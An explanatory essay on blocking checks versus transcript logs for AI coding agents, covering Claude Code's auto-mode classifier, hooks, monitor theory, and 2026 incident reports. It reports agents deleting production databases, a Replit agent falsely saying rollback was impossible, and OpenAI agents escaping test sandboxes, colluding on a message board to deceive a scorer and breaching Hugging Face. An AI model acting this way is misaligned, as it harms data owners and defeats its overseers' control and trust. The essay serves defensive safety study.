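Tests with deliberate attacks gave mixed evidence about how much the classifier itself contributes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never received, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

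In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had very little left to prevent. Automatic review had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic commissioned this test and notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

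The least favourable result for auto mode comes from a stress test that besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports secondhand. The test's 128 scenarios varied how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions in auto mode. Auto mode missed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 (19.8%) of the 111 acceptable ones.

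Many of the misses were actions that never reached the classifier. For the 160 actions that did, the error rates besthub.dev gives imply that the classifier missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked. Auto mode allowed the other 51 without sending them to the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

Even the remaining miss rate of 70.3% is far above Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure comes from actions in its employees' real sessions, while the stress test used scenarios written for the purpose. A model judged which actions in the stress test were excessive, although people verified its judgments. Sonnet 4.6 is an older model, and the result may not hold for the version of auto mode that Anthropic made the default in August. The result still shows that a classifier can perform much worse on one set of tasks than on another, so a company should test it on its own kind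 of work before relying on it.

### Delay

Every blocking check makes the agent wait, but neither of Anthropic's articles on auto mode reports how long the classifier takes. Auto mode limits the delay by skipping the classifier for file edits inside the project and by using a one-token answer for most other calls. The classifier also uses extra tokens, but Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for them.

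Claude Code's debug log records how long each script runs, so users can measure the delay from ordinary hooks. Hooks on the same call run in parallel, so the agent waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Docker's agent also runs its guards in parallel, but it runs hooks that rewrite arguments one after another, so their delays add up.

A person's attention is probably scarcer than computer time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers caught so few dangerous commands. That recommendation is consistent with the test results if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan for many reasons other than danger, but the difference suggests that they read some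 requests before answering.

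## Why a record cannot stop the action it records

A hook can block a deletion because the harness waits for its answer. The harness doesn't wait for anyone to read the transcript, which leads to a short argument:

1. To stop an action that the model has requested, something must make its execution depend on a verdict, so that the action doesn't run if the verdict is no.
2. Writing a transcript entry doesn't create that dependence, and neither does reading one.
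3. A transcript on its own therefore stops none of the actions it records.

"Verdict" includes a hook's reply, a person's answer to a permission prompt, and an operating system's refusal to delete a file from a read-only directory.

A transcript entry often comes too late, but an early one would not stop the action either. Suppose the harness in the disk-cleanup session wrote entry e6 to disk and waited a minute before starting `rm`. If it then started the command regardless of what anyone had read, the database would still be lost.

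If a person could press a stop button during the pause before the deletion, they might save the database. The pause and the button would work equally well if the harness showed the command on a screen and saved nothing. A hook that denies the deletion also works with transcript writing turned off.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security researchers worked out what a blocking check needs long before AI agents existed. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders off the machine. They didn't help against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run programs.

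The study's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. An agent is in a similar position to Anderson's user because it has legitimate access and can run almost any command, though it is usually not malicious.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. The examples from agents are new:

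| Requirement | How a check on an agent can fall short |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | The agent edits the settings file and removes the hook |
| The system always invokes it | A user inserts a file into the prompt with `@`, and no hook runs |
| It is small enough to analyse and test completely | A language model judges the calls, and nobody can test every input |

He applied them to the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware check kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

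Anthropic's classifier doesn't meet the size requirement either, which is why its published error rates matter so much. The script that protects `/srv` is short enough to meet the requirement, so anyone can read it and find its mistakes.

A transcript wouldn't be a reference monitor even if it met all three requirements, because it wouldn't control whether a call runs. This would be true even if the transcript were impossible to alter, included every call and came from a few lines of well-tested code.

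### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by following a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to break a rule. The monitor has access to the next step and a record of the run so far, but not to later steps.

Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ the statement that the run is acceptable. A rule that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

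- **The monitor can judge each run on its own.** A system obeys the rule exactly when $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ is true of every run $\sigma$ it can produce.
- **Later steps can't repair a violation.** If $\tau$ is an unacceptable beginning, every continuation of it is unacceptable too: $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$ for all $\sigma$. Otherwise the program might stop before the repair, so the monitor couldn't safely let it continue.
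- **Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.** If $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma)$, then $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$ for some $i$.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's examples include access control, which is a safety property, and a guarantee that a paid-for service eventually arrives, which isn't. This table applies his reasoning to agents:

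| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete anything under `/srv` | Yes | It can halt the run before the deletion |
| Never send a message after reading a file | Yes | It only has to remember whether the agent has read a file |
| Eventually report every deletion to the user | No | Halting the run can't produce a missing report |
| Never let a message depend on the contents of a secret file | No | One run isn't enough to judge this; it takes a comparison with runs in which the file held something else |
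| Never keep a user waiting for more than 60 seconds | No | The monitor can halt the agent but not the clock |

A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of one it can't enforce. For example, a company worried about leaks could forbid the agent to send anything after it has read a file, but this would also block many harmless messages. The strictest such rule, blocking every action, would prevent every leak but make the agent useless.

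Schneider also warns that a rule about sending messages covers only the ways of sending its author has identified, and others may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The `/srv` script had the same problem with deletions.

The rule about waiting time is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it. Schneider explains that a monitor must have enough control over the program to stop it from taking further steps, and no monitor can stop time from passing.

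### Observation without the power to halt

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this control part of the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. In its model, the monitor intercepts every action before it happens and checks it against the rule. If a controllable action would break the rule, the monitor halts the system. If the action is only observable, the monitor "detects the violation but cannot prevent it", even though it had the information in advance.

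Someone who can read a transcript but cannot control the harness is like a monitor that can observe every action but prevent none. Under the definition given by Basin and colleagues, such a monitor must accept the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet. If it has accepted a run $\tau$ at every step so far, it must also accept $\tau a$, where $a$ is the next action, because it can only observe $a$. It therefore accepts every possible run, so the only rule it can enforce is one that forbids nothing.

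A monitor may block an action because of an earlier one that it could only observe. Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure, and they prove that a monitor can enforce it. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can block logins until it has observed enough time pass. It can't enforce a rule that every request must get a delivery within three units, because it can't stop time from passing when a delivery is late.

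### A program that follows the file live

Software can read a transcript much faster than a person can. Suppose a program searches each new line of the disk-cleanup session's transcript for `rm -rf`. If it only sends an alert, the deletion continues while someone reads the alert.

A program that can also kill the agent and its commands is more useful. In the session, `rm` runs for about four seconds, so killing it after one second might save some files, though perhaps not a working database. How much survives depends on how soon the program acts, and it may start late because Claude Code doesn't wait for the transcript to reach the disk. If the agent deletes data through a cloud provider, the request may already be on the provider's server, and killing a process on the user's machine won't stop it.

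A developer could remove the race by making the harness hold each call until the program had approved the corresponding line. The program would then be a blocking check that reads its input from a file, and it would work just as well if the harness sent it that input directly.

### Asynchronous hooks

By default, Claude Code waits for a hook to finish, but users can turn this off with a single setting. If someone adds `"async": true` to the hook that protects `/srv`, Claude Code starts the script and carries on immediately. The script still receives the command `rm -rf /srv/old-data`, finds the same match and exits with code 2, but the database is lost because Claude Code didn't wait for that result.

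Anthropic explains that response fields such as `decision` and `permissionDecision` have no effect in an asynchronous hook, because the action they would have controlled has already completed. The `onFailure` setting, which can make an ordinary hook block the action if the hook fails, has no effect either.

An asynchronous hook can still influence later steps. When its process ends, Claude Code passes any message in the hook's `additionalContext` field to the model on the next conversation turn. This is useful for slow jobs, such as running a test suite after each file edit, because the model can fix any errors once the results arrive. In the disk-cleanup session, the message could warn the model that it has just deleted a live database.

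A hook without the `async` setting can have the same weakness by accident. If its script starts the safety check as a background process and then exits, Claude Code stops reading the output soon afterwards, and a denial printed after that doesn't block the call. Anthropic therefore advises script authors to print the decision before starting any background work.

### Using earlier steps to judge the next one

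One objection to this argument is that some blocking checks read the record. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls before it evaluates the next call. If the agent writes a harmful script to a file and later runs it, Anthropic has the classifier evaluate the script's contents.

Schneider uses a two-state machine to show how a monitor can use past steps. This one enforces the rule against sending a message after reading a file:

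| What has happened so far | The agent tries to read a file | The agent tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| It has read no file | Allow, and remember the read | Allow |
| It has read a file | Allow | Halt |

The record of the read doesn't stop the read, but the monitor can use it to stop a later message that hasn't been sent yet. This is consistent with the argument because the monitor's verdict applies to the next action, and the system waits for that verdict before acting.

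A hook that relied on Claude Code's transcript file for this memory could allow a message it should block, because the file lags behind the session and the agent may be able to edit it. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to the monitor's memory. A safer hook would run before every file read and record the read where the agent can't change it.

Giving the classifier more of the session's history doesn't always make it more accurate. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's explanations and the tools' output, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

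Auto mode also reviews work that an agent delegates to a child agent. Before the child starts, the classifier reviews the assignment and can refuse it. When the child returns its results, the classifier reviews the child's full history of actions, but at that point it can only attach a warning to the results. The warning may prevent the parent agent from acting on bad results, but it can't reverse anything the child did.

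### Logging an action before performing it

A system could be built so that no action runs until its log entry is saved to disk. The action would then depend on the record, which seems to contradict the second premise.

The action depends on the log because the harness waits for confirmation that the entry was saved, but that confirmation involves no judgment about the action. The harness logs `rm -rf /srv/old-data` the same way it logs `ls`. If the disk in the cleanup session were full, this harness would run neither the deletion nor the harmless `du` command, because it couldn't save an entry for either.

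The design enforces the rule that no action happens without a record. This safety property is valuable to an investigator, who would know that a crash had not hidden the last few commands. But stopping deletions requires a different rule.

### Harm built from many small steps

Stopping an agent late is much more useful when the agent does harm gradually. Suppose an agent has to remove duplicates from a list of 10,000 customers but deletes one genuine customer with each tool call. Someone who reads the transcript and stops the agent after 600 calls can't prevent those deletions, but keeps the other 9,400 customers on the list.

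A rough estimate of the exposure is the number of calls that the agent makes before anyone able to respond learns of the problem. If the agent makes $r$ calls per minute and the detection delay is $d$ minutes, the exposure is

$$N = r \times d.$$

At an invented rate of 20 calls per minute, a delay of 30 minutes gives $20 \times 30 = 600$ calls. The same rate gives these results for other delays:

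| Detection delay | Calls made by then |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 |
| 1 minute | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 600 |
| 7 hours | 8,400 |

An unattended run can realistically last seven hours. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at Nuro, an autonomous driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. Auto mode was on, so Claude Code checked the agent's actions during the night, but a person who first read the transcript in the morning could have learned of an action seven hours after it happened. The same engineer usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. At an invented rate of 20 calls a minute per session, four sessions would make 2,400 calls in 30 minutes.

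After someone learns of the problem, stopping the agent takes more time. If that person needs five minutes to find and stop the right process, an agent that makes 20 calls a minute will make another 100.

The estimate counts calls, but calls can differ greatly in the harm they do. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent deleted the company's production database and its recent backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider. A reader one minute behind would have been too late to prevent this, though the same reader could have saved nearly all of the 10,000 customers.

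A blocking check can put a firm limit on gradual harm. If the agent needs a person's approval after every 50 deletions, it can delete at most 50 customers without review. The check must count past deletions, and the harness must hold the next one until the person answers.

### Whether a later undo is enough

If people can undo the damage, reading the transcript afterwards is sometimes as good as blocking the action, depending on what the owner needs. Suppose someone restores the database on Sunday after the agent deleted it in the cleanup session. The rule "the database must work on Monday morning" can still be met, but the rule "never delete the database" has been permanently broken.

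A transcript rarely contains enough to restore anything. Entry e7 records that `rm` succeeded, but the transcript does not contain the 48 GB that the command deleted. Undoing an action requires a copy of the data that was made before the action and survives it.

Claude Code makes such copies for some file changes. Anthropic explains that its software kit for building agents can back up a file before an editing tool modifies it. A rewind then restores the modified files and deletes any the agent created. Claude Code makes the backup without checking whether the edit is a good idea.

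In Claude Code itself, this feature is on automatically, and each prompt from the user creates a checkpoint to which the user can return. Its coverage is limited:

| Change | Does a rewind restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a file with an editing tool | Yes |
| The agent changes or deletes a file with a shell command | Generally no |
| A child agent edits a file | Usually no, except for certain skills that run in the foreground |
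| A person or another session edits a file | Normally no, unless this session has edited the same file |
| The agent edits a file through a symbolic or hard link | No, Claude Code skips the file |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. The company advises users to keep using version control.

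In the cleanup session, the agent deleted the database with a shell command and never used an editing tool. The rewind menu would therefore offer to restore the conversation but not the files. If the user accepted, the conversation would return to a point before the deletion, but `/srv/old-data` would still be missing.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of deleted data being unexpectedly recovered happened in July 2025 at Replit, an online service in which an AI agent builds software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that a user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and told the service not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and evidently nothing in the system made the deletion wait for Lemkin's permission.

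The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback was impossible. This was wrong. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may mean that he started the rollback himself.

A transcript of this session would have contained the agent's false statement about the rollback, and anyone who relied on that statement might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's documentation was more reliable. According to a passage quoted in The Stack, a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and covers database changes.

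According to the same passage, a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, and also reverts the context of the conversation with the AI. Someone who wants to investigate a failure should therefore save the transcript before rolling back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to the rollback system and changes meant to prevent another deletion. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. If the separation works, an agent working on the development side can't reach the production database, whatever commands it issues.

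### Recoveries that were slower or incomplete

Lemkin was lucky that a usable copy existed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a case in which Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the infrastructure behind two websites. The command also deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots that their owner, Alexey Grigorev, had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

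PocketOS kept its recent backups on the same storage volume as the live database, so one call deleted both. At the time of Jacobs's report, the company had a usable backup that was three months old, and staff were reconstructing newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations, all of which came from outside the agent's session. Meanwhile, the company's customers had to do emergency work by hand.

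Grigorev has since added deletion protection and now runs destructive commands himself. He also plans to test regularly whether he can restore the database. It makes sense to prevent deletions as well as prepare for recovery, because even a complete recovery can leave a website offline for a day.

### Leaked data

A backup doesn't help when an agent sends confidential data outside the company, because the harm comes from the copy someone else now has. The recipient may promise to delete it, but the company usually can't verify that or rule out further copies. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode therefore list sending internal data outside as a form of irreversible loss, alongside mass deletion of cloud storage.

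In an example from Anthropic, an agent tries to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub's public text-sharing service. Auto mode is designed to block that command because the user may consider the script confidential. If the command runs and someone downloads the script, deleting the post doesn't remove their copy.

The transcript can still help limit the consequences. If it shows that the script contained an access key, the company can cancel the key and check whether anyone has used it. If the script contained patients' medical histories, the company cannot cancel those, but it can use the transcript to work out which patients it has to notify.

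## What later review of logs found in the agent incidents of 2026, and how late

In 2026, AI companies repeatedly had to do this kind of tracing because agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The table shows how long each developer took to find out.

| Case | Agents' action | Developer found out | Those affected learned from the developer | Delay before the developer found out |
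|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 days |
| New South Wales government website | June | 29 September | By 2 October | 91 to 120 days |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July | Up to about four months |
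| OpenAI training run that reached a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Not stated | About 15 minutes |

If OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days, the default retention period in Claude Code, the records of both Australian cases would have been deleted before anyone found the incidents.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. But according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents exchanged messages through an internal software repository, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

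Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and went to the police without knowing who was responsible. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could tell from its logs that the attacker was an autonomous agent, but not whose agent it was.

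OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI called, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Nine days after the first breach, the two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records.

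The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and gained administrator control of a group of its servers. They also solved one of the test tasks in the intended environment, three minutes before the shutdown began.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had found parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped.

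On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the repository unavailable. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders then took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance at the time of the July outage.

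The nine-day delay was only part of the problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the first breach, people had read enough of the record to know that agents were communicating in a way nobody had authorized. Reading it sooner would not have helped unless they had also decided to stop the run.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents took, but investigators needed the agents' messages and recorded reasoning to learn why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

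The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a flag, a piece of data that serves as proof that it broke into the target. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most of the activity on the board was about ways to deceive this scorer, such as staging a success that looked legitimate.

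Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI had not implemented the check that worried them, so an agent could have submitted its generated flag and passed.

OpenAI's own report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Both accounts describe cheating, and different agents may have had different aims. But Wijk and colleagues' version explains more of the evidence, because the agents could already generate the flags and many had concluded their tasks were impossible.

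The agents were often right that a task was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A team that wants to prevent a repeat can remove the unsolvable tasks, which it could not have identified from Hugging Face's logs.

The transcripts also show how the attack grew. One agent, which had named itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, to gather information for the other agents.

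Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but justified taking part as a way to help their peers and the shared research.

### What remained uncertain

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts could show how agents attacked, but not how many agents did not take part. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any transcript that mentioned the message board and supplied 1,196.

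To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity, but the set captured only a little over 90% of it because many of the transcripts had missing stretches. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

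The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, too much for people to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately.

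At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had faked, apparently all as small tests, so some of what the agents read was false. Wijk and colleagues could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so the investigators could not run it under other conditions to see what it would have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The article also mentions 44 incidents METR has documented in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

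OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. It also provided computing credits, though METR took no payment. Within that scope, the report is still the best evidence about the agents' aims, because it draws on their raw reasoning and describes its weaknesses in detail.

### The Australian government sites

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It opened both public and private files. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that OpenAI found the incident on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity and informed the Australian government on 10 September.

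Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments. The logs made it possible to tell the government about the access, but the government was notified 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had found the access 30 days before that notice, so faster detection would not have shortened those 30 days.

OpenAI took longer to find the New South Wales case but reported it sooner after finding it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, says that in June agents accessed a state government website and non-public historical data about bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and informed the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. It was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had given notice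 about since the start of September.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* refers to a series of reports of misbehaviour by AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The incidents dated back to April.

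The disclosure came between 91 and 120 days after the earliest breach, depending on when in April that breach happened. Anthropic must have known about the breaches before it announced them, so these figures are upper limits on how long it took to find them.

### Searching 50 petabytes

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its old records for other incidents. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, a Reuters story, puts those records at about 50 petabytes. That is roughly 130 million times the 379 megabytes of session files that Willison found on his own machine.

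OpenAI expects the search to take months. It first spoke of notifying dozens of organisations. *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, by Zahn, puts the number of organisations at more than 100 as of 26 September. The number of incidents may differ, since one agent can affect several organisations and several agents can affect the same one. Some agents only got around a subscription barrier, while others reached information meant for internal use. According to Reuters, the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe that OpenAI has found.

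The review costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, so 90 days would cost more than $45 million. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits on their much smaller set, or about $300 per transcript. The two costs aren't directly comparable, because their investigation went into far more depth than a search for unauthorized access requires. But in both cases, keeping the logs was a small part of the expense of using them.

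The size of the archive also affects which organisations are told first. The Guardian attributed the gap between the Medicare and New South Wales disclosures to the volume of data. If OpenAI has not yet searched the part of the archive that contains an organisation's case, that organisation may have no reason to examine its own systems.

### Review soon after a session

A company can avoid much of this delay by having a model review each transcript when the session ends. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI was already using in March. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they ended.

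Every action in a ten-minute session would be under review within 40 minutes, but the first action in a seven-hour session, like the overnight run at Nuro, could wait seven and a half hours. A review after a session ends can't stop that session, though it can lead someone to stop the next one.

This monitor could not have caught the July attack. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring for misaligned behaviour on coding work and was not running it in the security tests where the attack began.

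### Monitoring during a session

A company can intervene while an agent is still working only if it reviews the transcript as it grows. Examining actions together also helps, because an earlier step, such as the directory listing in the disk-cleanup session, can show that a later one is dangerous.

OpenAI described monitoring of action sequences in July 2026, when it reported problems with an unreleased model that its staff were using. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who says that the company took the system down for further testing, although this somewhat hindered its own work. Taking a model out of service stops all its later actions, which is much broader than blocking one tool call.

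After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more training and test runs. It described the system in a post of 29 October, which Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* summarizes. There are four layers, each more expensive to run than the one before:

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
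| 1 | A reviewing model | The recent conversation, including reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network logs and other system records |

Each layer normally passes on only the activity it finds suspicious. Because the classifiers may not recognize a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. The last layer decides whether to alert a person.

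This system issues an alert instead of blocking a command, as a hook would. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the targets that OpenAI set in August. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute could make 1,200 in the hour these two limits allow.

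OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. That is a permanent expense, but it may be cheaper than searching years of old records after an incident.

### Fifteen minutes to detect, over two hours to stop

A real incident tested the system on 20 September. During a training run, an agent had to find biographical information, and its search tools did not return enough. The agent contacted a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access, and sent it at least 20 queries.

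The monitors flagged this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. The Israeli news site Srugim reports in *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* that an automatic stop mechanism did not activate, so the run went on until an employee stopped it by hand.

About nine-tenths of the time between the first contact and the shutdown therefore came after the alert. Even instant detection would have saved only 15 minutes. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found similar cases whose seriousness its monitors had underrated. Sometimes the reviewers saw that an agent had failed to get the information it was searching for and wrongly concluded that it had not reached the outside service.

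In the UK AI Security Institute's test runs in July, an alert during the activity reportedly led to containment within an hour. That is much faster than two and a half hours but can still be too slow. At Hugging Face, agents posted stolen production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak. Once hundreds of agents had access to those credentials, stopping the agent that took them would not have been enough.

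### Whether the new monitors would have been in time

OpenAI tested its October system on the recorded activity from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, according to the company, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents well before they could access external services.

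The last part is hard to reconcile with the timeline that OpenAI published in August. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier, at 22:38 on 9 July, agents had already reached the public internet. They had also run code at 08:30 that morning in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

The alert could have protected Hugging Face, but not Modal's customer unless it came much more than 30 hours ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the test. The test also covers only the alert, not the response to it, and the on-call staff had an alert on 27 June too.

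### Attribution and prevention

The strongest argument for keeping these logs is what organisations have learned from them. Hugging Face had already ended the attack but did not know who was behind it until OpenAI compared records with it. The first known notice to the Australian sites came from OpenAI's review. Without an archive, those governments might never have learned that an agent had opened their files, in which case they could not have checked what it had taken or closed the gap.

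Reviewing the logs did not prevent the first harmful act in any of the five cases, but it gave early warnings that people could have used to stop later ones. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the run on 27 June and not resumed such tests until they understood the message board, the attack in July might not have happened.

A check on each action could have worked without anyone recognizing the pattern in advance. Codex's automatic review, which checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, was not active in the July tests. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Some could still have gotten through, and agents that share what they learn could try many variations.

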